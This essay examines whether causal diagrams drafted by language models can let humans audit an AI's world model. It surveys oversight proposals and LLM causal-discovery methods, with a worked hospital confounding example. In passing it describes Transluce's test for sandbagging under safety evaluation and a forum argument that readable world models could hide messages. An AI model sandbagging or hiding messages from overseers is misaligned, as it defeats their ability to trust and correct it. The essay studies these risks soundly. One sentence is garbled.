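# Can causal diagrams drafted by AI models serve as auditable world models for human oversight?

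## What is a causal diagram, and why would an overseer want an AI to draw one?

A causal diagram is a drawing of what causes what in some situation. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another stands for the claim that the first directly affects the second. In the formal version, the directed acyclic graph (DAG), every arrow runs one way and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Epidemiologists often have to judge the effect of a drug or a habit without an experiment, and since the late 1990s many have drawn these diagrams to lay out their assumptions before analysing the data. More recently, AI safety researchers have proposed something similar for AI systems. A system would write out its world model, which is its representation of how a situation works and what would follow from an action, in a form people can inspect before acting on its advice.

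### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital asks a language model whether to keep using a certain treatment. The model finds in the patient records that treated patients die more often than untreated patients of the same age, and it advises the hospital to stop. It includes the diagram on the left below with its advice. But doctors at this hospital give the treatment mostly to the most severely ill patients, and the diagram on the right includes that fact.

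```
  As the AI drew it                 With severity added

            age                               age
           /   \                             /   \
          v     v                           v     v
  treatment --> death               treatment --> death


^     ^


\   /


severity
```

Treatment, death, age and severity are nodes, and each stands for one variable. *How to use directed acyclic graphs*, a guide for clinical researchers (Feeney, Hartwig and Davies, 2025), defines an arrow to mean that intervening to change the variable at its tail would change the variable at its head for at least one person in the population. The arrow doesn't show how large the effect is or whether it helps or harms. Leaving two nodes unconnected is a stronger claim than drawing an arrow, because it means that neither variable directly affects the other in any patient.

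A causal diagram cannot contain loops because a variable cannot change its own past. If treatment alters severity and severity then alters treatment, the diagram needs one node for Monday's severity and another for Tuesday's.

Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. Very ill patients are more likely both to get the treatment and to die, so treatment and death would be correlated in the records even if the treatment did nothing. This can make a treatment that lowers deaths among both mild and severe cases appear to raise them overall. Age is also a confounder, and the AI adjusted for it, or held it constant, by comparing patients of the same age. Analysts adjust for a variable by matching similar patients, splitting the data into groups or adding the variable to a regression.

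Suppose instead that the treatment lowers blood pressure, and low blood pressure causes some deaths. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a variable on the path by which the cause produces the outcome. Adjusting for it would remove part of the effect that the hospital wants to measure. The diagram can safely omit blood pressure here, because "directly" only means that no other node in the diagram lies between the cause and the outcome. The arrow from treatment to death includes every route that the diagram doesn't show.

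A collider is a common effect of two variables. Suppose the hospital moves patients to intensive care either because they are severely ill or because the treatment requires close monitoring. An untreated patient in intensive care is then almost certainly very ill, whereas a treated one may be there only for monitoring. An analyst who looked only at intensive-care patients would compare treated patients with an unusually sick group, and the treatment would look safer than it is. Adjusting for a collider can thus create a non-causal association, so adding variables to an analysis does not always improve it.

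Put together, these ideas give a rule for reading an adjustment set off a diagram, that is, the variables that an analyst must hold constant to estimate an effect without confounding. A path is any route between two nodes along the arrows, whichever way they point. A back-door path from treatment to death is one that starts with an arrow pointing into treatment, such as treatment ← age → death. Adjusting for a variable on the path blocks it, unless that variable is a collider. A collider blocks its path by itself, and adjusting for the collider, or for one of its effects, opens the path again. To find an adjustment set, then:

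1. List every back-door path from the treatment to the outcome.
2. Choose variables that between them block all of these paths, and check that adjusting for them opens no new one.
3. Use nothing that the treatment itself affects, which rules out blood pressure and transfer to intensive care.

The left-hand diagram has one back-door path, through age, so its adjustment set is age alone. The right-hand diagram has a second, through severity, so its adjustment set is age and severity. Sometimes more than one adjustment set works. In an example from Feeney and colleagues, socioeconomic position affects heavy drinking directly and affects death through a sedentary job, and adjusting for either the position or the job is enough. A researcher who never measured socioeconomic position can therefore adjust for the job instead. In another of their diagrams, dietary quality is an unmeasured common cause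 of drinking and death, and no other variable can be adjusted for in its place.

The hospital's AI applied the rule correctly to its own diagram, and someone who checked only its statistics would find no fault in them. But a ward doctor who looked at the diagram might notice at once that it left out the severity of the illness. Overseers would want the diagram mainly because they hope to catch mistakes like this.

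Epidemiologists had criteria for confounding long before they had this graphical rule. Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999), in *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research*, introduced them to formal methods recently developed in work on expert systems and robotics. The paper used these methods to show that the traditional criteria could fail when an analyst had to consider several potential confounders together, and explained how to fix them. Epidemiologists still use diagrams for a fairly narrow purpose. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference*, describes it as finding sources of association between a treatment and an outcome that would exist without any causal effect, and calls every other use "off-label". An overseer who wants a diagram to show whatever an AI assumes about a situation would be using it for more than epidemiologists usually do.

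### Proposals for AI systems that state their world models

An overseer needs more than a test of the AI's predictions, because an AI can predict well and still give bad advice. The hospital's AI correctly predicts that treated patients there will keep dying more often. Its advice is bad because it concerns what would happen if doctors changed their practice, which the records alone are not enough to determine. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, draws the same distinction for self-driving cars. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, while the engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer that a world model is safe.

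Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes a more radical version of the argument. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. After seeing 120 correct answers, a tester still has no grounds for trusting the next one. If the program instead used a short procedure that people understand, the tester could reason about every product at once. Worden takes neural networks to be like the table, which seems too strong, because a network's success on many varied cases is some evidence about similar ones. He also argues that a world model meant to restrain an AI has to cover the social world as well as the physical one. The hospital example supports this, since the arrow from severity to treatment comes from how doctors prescribe, which pharmacology alone would not reveal.

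Plans for having AI systems write such models differ in who writes them and who checks them. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (davidad) proposes that AI services he calls modellers build formal models of real-world data, inspired by human ideas, and that people review them much as programmers review one another's code. A version-control system, like those used for software, would record every edit to each piece of the causal model, which stakeholders had reviewed it, where they deferred to one another and where they agreed to disagree. In the hospital example, a cardiologist might have approved the arrow from treatment to death while the arrow from age to treatment had not yet been reviewed. Some modellers would instead look for sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. Doctors might be surprised,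 for example, by a forecast that deaths among their sickest patients will fall once the treatment stops.

In the discussion under the post, a sceptic doubts that people can evaluate formal statements of even a few hundred lines. The reply cites Google's codebase, where at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines, and suggests that the best formal descriptions may be very compact. It says AI assistants can help with the review, but warns that reading a language model's output cannot replace understanding the formal model. The codebase is an imperfect comparison because programmers can run code to see whether it works, while the hospital cannot run its diagram. The architecture was a draft plan, and in March 2024 davidad added a note saying it had been largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his programme thesis at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

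*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a wider family of designs with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or at least bounds the probability that it does. The paper ranks possible world models from level 0, where there is no explicit model and the assumptions are implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and so needs no model. At level 1, the model is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a learning system generates causal models, and people test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to scientists' existing models. Level 3, the closest to an audited diagram, uses causal models that human experts in the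 subject have fully audited, and machine learning may have helped generate them. Level 4 would require proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law.

The authors also consider having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that describes how chance and causes together produce outcomes. They think such programs could be readable by default and that accuracy would be the harder problem. Theirs is a position paper, though it cites models that engineers have built by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Any safety proof still depends on the world model being accurate. A verifier could correctly prove that stopping the treatment saves lives in a model built on the left-hand diagram, and patients would die if the treatment were then stopped. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation to account for possible errors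 in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per step and 100 steps, that lower bound is about 37%. The calculation requires someone to put a number on ε, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for an omission nobody has noticed.

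*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a related design called "Scientist AI". It would consist of a world model that generates causal theories to explain observations and an inference machine that answers questions using those theories. Each theory, or piece of one, would name some statements about the world and specify which are direct causes of which. The system would keep many theories, give more weight to those that fit the data better and can be stated more briefly, and average over them when it answers. If two theories explained the hospital's records equally well and only one implied that the treatment was harmful, the AI would report an intermediate probability of harm, whereas the AI in the example reported a verdict. However, if the records contain no measure of severity, a theory without a severity node may fit them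 as well as a theory with one, and would then receive more weight because it is shorter. Evidence from elsewhere, such as the medical literature, would have to correct for that.

People could read the theories, but the inference machine that applies them is a neural network, because exact calculation over all the theories is infeasible. According to the plan, the network's answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable", as a human expert's intuitive answer often is. In early 2025 the underlying methods had produced causal theories only in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those of the leading AI systems.

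The project has had its own organisation since June 2025, when Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported that Canada and Germany would give it up to $300 million. Bengio (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proves that under certain assumptions about training, there is only a small probability that the Predictor, the core of the system, will cause more than a set amount of harm when surrounded by guardrails. The proof does not cover whether an outsider can follow how the Predictor reaches an answer. LawZero nonetheless promises "fully interpretable and auditable predictions", which is more than the 2025 plan offered. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* described the system as still under construction.

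*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026), from the University of York, proposes models that safety engineers would use to trace hazards to their causes and derive safety requirements. The models describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely, including its surroundings and internal state, in a form that people can interpret and a machine can verify. The published examples come from autonomous driving. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that the AI agent itself learn a model open to formal analysis and refine it as it acts, but this is a vision paper that outlines a direction for research.

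*Foundation Models for Oversight*, from the research lab Transluce, applies the idea to AI systems themselves. The "world" is the AI model under examination, and an AI assistant writes short Python programs that intervene on it and measure what happens. To look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, a program would give the model the same tasks twice, once with a notice that this is a safety evaluation, and have a second model rate the answers from 0 to 10. A drop of more than 1.5 points with the notice would count as sandbagging. A person can then run the program and examine the data instead of relying on the assistant's word. Transluce plans to train the assistant on about 100,000 such programs with about 10,000 inputs each. Much of the approach's strength comes from being able to rerun an AI model thousands of times under altered conditions, which a hospital cannot do with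 its patients.

### The cost of making a world model readable

Readable world models may be worse models. A comment under *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a post on an online forum, argues this about a design in which a language model writes its world model out as text and then consults it to plan. The commenter expects the text to drift towards wordings and concepts that people cannot follow. Forcing it to look normal would still leave many places to hide messages. Even if overseers prevented that, they would face terabytes of densely connected text, and every query would produce more than anyone could sort through. Each small step of reasoning would also need a full run of the language model, which the commenter thinks would take more computing power than anyone could supply. The two problems compound each other, so the harder people push for readability, the more "wasteful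 and impractical" the world model becomes.

*Research Agenda*, a 2025 post that proposes building readable world models without an agent attached, replies that people already have such models. They understand a complicated thing by dividing it into parts, each simple enough to hold in mind once they have grasped the earlier ones. The post also borrows a result from computer science: a program written in one general-purpose language can run in another through an interpreter, whose length depends on the two languages and not on the program's length. Translating a world model into terms people know should therefore add only a fixed length. The post argues that earlier attempts at symbolic AI failed because symbols are a poor medium to learn in, but that a learning process can still produce its result in symbols.

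This reply seems to me-free arithmetic about translation to prove less than it needs.

A short interpreter does not settle the dispute, because it guarantees that a translation exists but not that a person can read it. The appeal to human minds is also incomplete. People find their own world models intelligible from the inside, but they cannot write them down in full for an auditor, and the post concedes in a footnote that some parts may be accessible only through intuition. The post also describes one of its three main subproblems as "basically greenfield".

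Dalrymple and colleagues accept that readability and accuracy may sometimes conflict, especially when the model has to include human behaviour. They propose letting the model specify a set of things a person might do, without predicting which, and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. They respond to the broader complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

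The objection is much weaker when the audit covers a single decision. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model needs only enough detail for its purpose, and a diagram with ten nodes takes almost no effort to write. But a diagram that small is readable because its author left out nearly everything, and in the hospital example the AI's omissions included severity.

### What makes a diagram auditable

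An overseer therefore needs more from a diagram than legibility. There are four requirements, and a diagram can meet some without meeting the others.

The diagram must be readable enough that someone who knows the subject can tell what each node stands for and what each arrow or missing arrow means. The left-hand hospital diagram easily meets this standard. A graph with four hundred nodes would fail, and so would a small one with a node labelled "patient factors".

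The diagram must also be complete enough for its purpose, which means that it leaves out nothing that would change the answer to the question at hand. If a hospital wants to know the total effect of the treatment on deaths, the diagram can omit blood pressure but not severity, a real confounder that the AI left out. One item on Feeney and colleagues' checklist is whether whoever drew the diagram gave good reasons for omitting variables and connections. Bulbulia advises researchers to assume that unmeasured common causes exist even when the diagram shows none, and to work out how strong they would have to be to compromise the findings.

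A diagram is testable if observation or experiment could contradict what it implies. Most testable implications come from missing arrows, because a missing arrow often implies that two variables should be unrelated once an analyst holds certain others constant. The left-hand diagram has an arrow between every pair of nodes, so it makes no prediction of that kind, and records of age, treatment and death could not show it to be wrong, however many patients they covered. A trial that assigned the treatment at random could still show that the advice was wrong.

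Finally, the diagram must be in use, meaning that the AI's answer depends on it. An explanation or diagram is faithful if it shows what an answer in fact depends on. Feeney and colleagues similarly ask human researchers whether the graph explicitly guided the analysis. davidad would ensure this dependence by making the formal world model the planning AI's only source of information. A drafted diagram, which a language model writes first and then offers to people for review, lacks this assurance because the model may have reached its advice by another route. Suppose the ward doctor adds severity to the left-hand diagram and hands it back. If the diagram is in use, the AI will now compare patients of equal age and equal severity, and its advice may change. If the AI gives the same advice whatever the doctor draws, editing the diagram does not help correct the decision.

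## How does a language model turn a situation into a causal graph?

In most published procedures for drafting a causal diagram, a person chooses the nodes and the language model only draws arrows between them. If the hospital's staff had listed only treatment, age and death, most of these procedures could not have shown them that severity was missing.

### One prompt for the whole graph

The simplest method is to ask the model for the whole graph in one prompt. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt about Alzheimer's disease. It gives some medical context and eleven variable names, each with a one-line description, then asks for a causal graph over all of them. A checklist tells the model to include only direct causes, avoid loops, keep the arrows few and copy the names exactly. The model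 may reason briefly before writing its arrows between two tags, one per line. A program then extracts the tagged arrows and discards any that contain a name not on the list.

Suppose the hospital used this procedure with its three variables. The model's reasoning might correctly identify severity as a cause of both treatment and death, and its answer might even include an arrow from severity to death. The program would delete that arrow, and the ward doctor would receive a diagram without severity.

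A missing arrow in such a graph is also hard to interpret, because the model may have evaluated the two variables and found no direct effect, or it may never have evaluated them together.

Nagesh and colleagues' own method, GoT-CD, combines several drafts. One request produces three complete graphs. A program gives each graph a point per arrow, adds three points if the graph has no loops, subtracts four if it has any, and deducts points if there are very few or very many arrows. The model then merges the best two graphs, using only arrows that appear in at least one of them, and edits the result. Finally, the program rebuilds the graph one arrow at a time, starting with the arrows that appeared in the most drafts and skipping any that would close a loop. The method takes three requests regardless of the number of variables. However, the score depends only on the graph's shape, so reversing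 every arrow in a loop-free draft would not change the score, even if the graph then showed death causing treatment.

### One question per pair of variables

The older approach is to ask the model about two variables at a time. In the wording given in *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the model reads descriptions of A and B and picks one of three options: changing A changes B, changing B changes A, or there is no causal relationship. A graph with n variables has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each requiring a question. The 12-variable graph on which earlier researchers had tried the method has 66 pairs, while a 221-variable graph of neuropathic pain would need 24,310 questions.

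An auditor can trace every missing arrow to an explicit answer, but the questions don't separate direct effects from indirect ones. If the treatment affects deaths only by lowering blood pressure, changing the treatment still changes deaths, so the correct answer adds an arrow from treatment to death alongside the two arrows through blood pressure. This may be one reason pairwise graphs have so many arrows. Nagesh and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, joined 134 of the 190 pairs in a 20-variable graph about heart disease in newborns, whereas the reference graph has 25 arrows. A graph with so many arrows leaves few missing ones to test. Separate answers can also form a loop, which happened in two of five runs.

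*IRIS* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has the model consult documents instead of relying on its memory. For a claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer", the system searches academic websites for documents that mention both terms. The model labels each document as supporting the claim, refuting it or unrelated to it, and the system adds an arrow from smoking to lung cancer if most of the documents support the claim. A reviewer could then look up the documents behind that arrow. The system also adds arrows based on statistical analysis of data it extracts from documents. It permits loops, so its output is not always a DAG. A run takes about 15 hours on average.

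Tree-Query, the method of Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-by-Step Causality*, replaces the single question about each pair with four. Is there a back-door path between the two variables? Are they independent? Do they have a hidden common cause? Which one affects the other? Several "experts", which are the same language model under different instructions, vote yes or no on each question. Then three hostile personas, named Contrarian, Deceiver and Hater, argue for the opposite answer and the experts vote again. The confidence in an answer is

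c = (2p − 1)(1 − d)

where p is the majority's share of the original vote and d is the average proportional change in that share after the hostile arguments. If nine of ten votes are yes and the number falls to six after each persona has argued, p is 0.9, d is one third and the confidence is about 0.53.

Ding and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as experts are added, provided that each expert is wrong less than half the time and their errors are roughly independent. The independence assumption is doubtful for copies of one model. If the model's training text didn't include the fact that doctors reserve a drug for their sickest patients, a hundred copies will probably all miss it. Still, the method produces fewer mistakes than asking the model a single direct question. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the average number of wrong, missing or reversed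 arrows per graph fell from 52.3 to 31.4.

Tree-Query can also flag a missing variable, which a whole-graph prompt with a fixed list cannot do. When it finds a hidden common cause, it draws a double-headed arrow between the two variables. In one example, Ding and colleagues gave it only diet and weight, and it reported a hidden common cause with confidence 0.67. That confidence fell to 0.24 when they added exercise, and to 0.03 when they also added basal metabolic rate. Its confidence that diet affects weight stayed at 0.97 or 0.98 throughout. The double-headed arrow doesn't identify the missing variable, and the researchers thought of exercise and metabolic rate themselves.

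### Searching outward from a cause

Jiralerspong and colleagues reduced the number of questions by asking for all the effects of one variable together. Their procedure, a breadth-first search, works as follows:

1. Show the model the full list of variables and ask which of them none of the others affects.
2. Take one of these variables, show the model the arrows found so far, and ask which variables on the list it causes.
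3. Add the new arrows, except any that would close a loop, and put the newly found effects in a queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next variable in the queue until the queue is empty.

The pain graph with 221 variables then needs at most 222 requests. But an early mistake can block a later correction. If the model first outputs an arrow from treatment to severity, the program will reject a later arrow from severity to treatment because the two would form a loop. If the first arrow was wrong, a reviewer who saw only the finished graph would not know that the correct one had been rejected.

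Here too, a person supplies the list of variables. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 47 studies of causal discovery with language models, and in nearly all of them the prompt contained information about the variables. Wu and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict words has no theoretical basis for identifying causes, so it should be used only to speed up a statistical search and never to decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points.

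### Asking for missing variables

An overseer can ask about omissions separately. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gave four models a summary of each of four published studies and had them name three confounders that the researchers had not measured. For a study of smoking and pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, all four models named genetic susceptibility and exposures at work, such as dust, which are both plausible.

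Feng and colleagues' system includes a similar step. The model reads the retrieved documents and proposes variables that might affect those on the original list or be affected by them. The system keeps a proposed variable if most of the relevant documents support a causal link, or if web documents mention the variable together with the original ones unusually often. To test this step, the researchers removed one variable at a time from six expert-drawn graphs and counted how often the system proposed the missing one. A plain prompt to GPT-4o recovered between 22% and 50% of the removed variables, depending on the graph, while the full system recovered between 50% and 100%.

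This task is easier than the hospital's because experts had already thought to include each removed variable. A method that relies on published documents would probably propose severity, which medical papers discuss often, but would be much less likely to find a prescribing habit specific to one hospital.

### Chains between a cause and an effect

Some procedures start from a sentence instead of a list. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) take a claim from an online discussion, such as that climate change causes drought, and have a model generate the intermediate events, which the text does not state. One chain might run from climate change to altered precipitation, then to more periods of low rainfall, and then to drought.

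They compare three ways of building the graph. The model can write it in one go, list all the plausible chains for a program to merge, or extend chains one event at a time by completing the phrase "this leads to". In the third, a search program tries three continuations at each point and blocks words that the chain has already used. It then has the model continue for up to eight events and rewards the route if it reaches the stated effect, whether or not the links are true.

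The arrows were difficult to check. Allein and Moens compiled a database of 1,560 causal pairs from United Nations climate reports. The one-prompt method drew 981 arrows for claims from Reddit. Only five could be checked against the database, and all five were correct. A longer step-by-step search drew 3,734 arrows, of which 21 could be checked. Eleven agreed with the database and ten ran in the opposite direction. The same search did better on claims from X, where 73 of 88 were correct.

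By definition, the starting cause in these graphs has only outgoing arrows. A confounder needs an arrow into the cause, so the graphs cannot include one. This restriction does no harm for Allein and Moens's purpose, which is to lay out the explanation that people have in mind, whether or not it is true. But an overseer who read an adjustment set off such a graph would always conclude that there was nothing to adjust for.

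### Causal-Audit

Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, use chains like these to answer questions. Their system, published in July 2026, takes a question about whether some change would make an outcome more or less likely, with no accompanying text or data. It works in seven steps:

1. **Query extraction.** The model copies the cause and the outcome from the question and rewrites the outcome as a neutral noun phrase. In "Does the treatment make fewer deaths more likely?", the outcome becomes "deaths", and the program stores "fewer" so that it can translate the answer back at the end.
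2. **Target-aware expansion.** Starting from the cause, the model proposes up to three direct effects of each node and marks each as an increase or a decrease. The prompt includes the outcome as a hint and a list of nodes to avoid. The model also compares each new node with the outcome, and the program discards unrelated ones. It keeps the two most promising nodes for the next round, for at most four rounds. If the search finds a node very close to the outcome but not the outcome itself, the model may join the two with an extra link called a bridge edge.
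3. **Premise check.** The program collects the paths from cause to outcome and drops any with a node that contradicts the question. A path through "patient refuses treatment" would fail.
4. **Edge scores.** For each arrow, the model estimates whether removing or reversing the cause would change the effect. The result is a number from 0 to 1.
5. **Path score.** The program multiplies the edge scores along each path and drops paths below a cutoff, which was 0.6 in the experiments.
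6. **Signed aggregation.** A path is positive if it makes the outcome more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Two decreases in a row make an increase. The weight of a path is its score times e^(−γb), where b is the number of bridge edges and γ sets the penalty for each. With W⁺ and W⁻ as the total weights of the positive and negative paths, and n as the number of paths, the graph's confidence is |W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻) × ln(1 + n). The heavier side gives the graph's answer.
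7. **Final rule.** The model reads the surviving paths and gives its own answer. The graph's answer stands if its confidence exceeds a threshold or if the model agrees with it. Otherwise the model's answer wins.

Suppose the hospital asks whether its treatment makes death more or less likely, and the search finds one path for each answer. The scores are invented, and γ is 0.5.

| | Positive path | Negative path |
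|---|---|---|
| Chain | treatment → blood pressure → risk of dying → death | treatment → infection → death |
| Edge scores | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Path score | 0.648 | 0.42 |
| Bridge edges | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.393 | 0.42 |

The negative path has slightly more weight, so the graph's answer is "less". Its confidence is 0.027 / 0.813 × ln 3, or about 0.036. If that is below the threshold and the model's answer is "more", the hospital receives the answer "more" with a graph that supports "less".

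The example assumes a cutoff of 0.42 or lower in step 5. The experiments used 0.6, which would remove the negative path and change the graph's answer to "more", with a confidence of ln 2 (about 0.69). A single surviving path always gets this confidence, whether its score is 0.61 or 1, because the formula depends on how far the paths agree and how many there are, not on their overall strength.

A language model, rather than a person, performs the "audit" in the system's name. In step 4, the model is prompted to act as a "Scientific Logic Judge" and decide whether actively increasing A would tend to change B as claimed. The requested answer is only true or false, although the formula needs a number between 0 and 1. In the experiments, the same model proposed and checked the arrows. Allein and Moens decided against using a language model as judge in their own study because they considered its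 causal reasoning too unstable.

A worked case from Lan and colleagues supports that caution. The question is whether a patient who has noticed no fatigue, aches or similar symptoms is more or less likely to have Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. In one path of the graph, having no symptoms leads to *worse* overall health, and better health leads to a *higher* probability of Chagas. In another, a higher probability of infection lowers the probability of Chagas. These two paths outweighed a third, and the system gave the correct answer, "less". The arrows passed the automated audit with scores of roughly 0.9 to 1.0, but a doctor who read the graph would immediately reject both paths, so the graph was readable enough to expose errors that the audit missed.

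Lan and colleagues tested the system with three small language models (seven or eight billion parameters) on 200 medical questions (DDXPlus-CausalEffect), 212 science questions (WIQA) and 100 general questions built from causal claims on the web (CauseNet). They compared it with direct answering and three kinds of step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought, tree of thoughts and graph of thoughts). The table gives the best percentage of correct answers from several attempts.

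| Benchmark | Model | Direct | Chain | Graph | Tree | Causal-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| Medical | Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 74.5 |
| Medical | Ministral-3-8B | 42.5 | 52.5 | 43.0 | 60.5 | 81.5 |
| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 67.9 |
| Science | Mistral-7B | 31.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 37.3 | 65.1 |
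| Science | Ministral-3-8B | 44.3 | 54.7 | 56.1 | 51.9 | 60.4 |
| General | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| General | Mistral-7B | 72.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 87.0 |
| General | Ministral-3-8B | 66.0 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 79.0 |

Causal-Audit scored highest in all nine comparisons. Its lead over the best baseline ranged from one percentage point (two questions out of 200) to 28.5 points. Some baselines were weak, with several scoring below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On the science questions with Llama, the researchers also tried twelve search settings, which scored between 62.3% and 67.9%. The table shows the highest of these scores, but the lowest also beat every baseline.

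The medical score is weak evidence of causal knowledge, because the "correct" answer is "more" if the disease is more common among patients with the finding than among those without it. By that rule, "more deaths" would be the correct answer about the hospital's treatment, based on the hospital's own records. On the general questions, the correct answer comes from multiplying the signs along a chain of claims, which is also how Causal-Audit computes a path's direction.

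The question supplies the cause and the outcome, and the model chooses every other variable. But it only searches forward from the cause to its effects, so it would never reach severity, which affects the treatment rather than resulting from it.

### A graph that a program runs

In Causal-Audit, the language model can overrule the graph. CASSANDRA, a planning system by Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), has no such step, because a planner uses the graph to simulate the results of each action. In one test, the planner sets prices and buys stock for a simulated coffee shop over 50 days. The simulator defines the variables, which include money, coffee and milk stocks, customers, satisfaction and cleanliness.

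The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes ordinary code for effects that involve no chance, such as paying salaries. For uncertain effects, it orders the variables from cause to effect, then proposes arrows that follow that order. A search program alters the arrows, favouring graphs that fit past records, have few arrows and are rated plausible by the language model. A neural network for each variable then learns how the variable depends on its causes. The first draft of the graph left the milk stock unconnected. The search used the past records to add an arrow from satisfaction to the same day's customers, but also a false one between the coffee and milk stocks.

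With this graph, the planner finished with an average of 9,951 in its budget. It finished with 4,853 when the model treated the variables as independent, and with 1,670 when the search started from a random graph and did not use the language model. All the versions predicted the next day about equally well, so an overseer who compared only their predictions would not have known which one to plan with. In a harder theme-park simulation, 95% of runs with the full system avoided bankruptcy for 50 days, compared with 29% of runs that treated the variables as independent.

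A reader could still misunderstand CASSANDRA's graph, because its arrows show only effects within a single day, while the neural networks also receive all of the previous day's values. If the graph has no arrow from cleanliness to customers, a dirty shop loses no customers directly that day, but the planner may still predict fewer customers the next day.

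## Which assumptions does a diagram show, and which does it hide?

A causal diagram shows which variables its author included, which pairs the author connected, and the direction of each claimed effect. These are harder to read in larger diagrams. *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools* (Ellison and Rhoma, 2025) reports that researchers who counted the variables and arrows in 144 published diagrams made errors in 39% of them. Other assumptions have no symbol, or appear only as a missing arrow between two variables.

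### What the notation leaves out

An arrow omits an effect's form as well as its size and sign. The hospital's diagram would look the same whether the treatment helped at every dose or helped at low doses and harmed at high ones. It would even look the same if the treatment saved 50 patients and killed 50 others, leaving the death rate unchanged. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) note in *Causal Diagrams* that individual effects can cancel out in this way. The standard notation also has no good way to show that a treatment works only in severe cases.

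A diagram without effect sizes can show that a bias is possible, but not whether it is large enough to matter. Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference*, give the example of a study of obesity and pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. Smoking affects both, so the analyst should adjust for it. But smoking is also a collider, because socioeconomic position and an addictive personality both affect it. Socioeconomic position also affects pre-eclampsia, and personality also affects obesity, so adjusting for smoking opens a false path between the two conditions. An analyst who has measured neither socioeconomic position nor personality must accept either the bias from adjusting for smoking or the bias from not adjusting, and the diagram doesn't show which is larger. Pearce and Lawlor lean towards adjusting, because smoking is so closely connected to both conditions.

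A node's label can hide disagreement about what the variable is. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, point out that "had there been no obesity" is ambiguous, because losing weight from the waist and from the hips may have different consequences. Two doctors could approve the arrow from treatment to death while thinking of different doses. The diagram also doesn't show the population, so Bulbulia has researchers state their question and target population before they draw. For example, the arrow from severity to treatment would be wrong at a hospital where doctors prescribed without regard to severity.

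Timing can be hard to establish. When Ellison and Rhoma redrew a published diagram about two procedures and kidney injury, they needed more than 240 alternative versions to allow for uncertainty about when two of the variables had taken their values. Feedback is also hard to represent. Separate nodes for separate times can capture some of it, and Van Cauwenberg, De Paepe and Poppe (2023), in *Lost without a cause*, also suggest drawing one diagram for each possible direction and comparing the results. Pearce and Lawlor doubt that a DAG can readily summarise complex systems with many feedback loops.

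Finally, an arrow based on a large trial looks the same as one based on a guess. Ellison and Rhoma want authors to report what each diagram is for and whether they drew it from theory, speculation or the order of events. Notes beside the diagram could supply most of this information, and a language model could draft them quickly, though missing arrows are harder to annotate.

### The claim behind a missing arrow

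An arrow allows a direct effect of any size, but a missing arrow fixes that effect at exactly zero. Bollen and Pearl (2012), in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, therefore call the claim of no effect a strong assumption and the claim of some effect a weak one. They usually take an arrow to mean that the effect is not zero. Suzuki and colleagues would also draw an arrow when a researcher is merely unwilling to assume that there is no effect, so for them an arrow may mean only that the researcher is unsure. The sociologist Felix Elwert, quoted in the blog post *Causal Diagrams* (2018), says that arrows represent "the analyst's ignorance" and missing arrows "definitive claims of knowledge".

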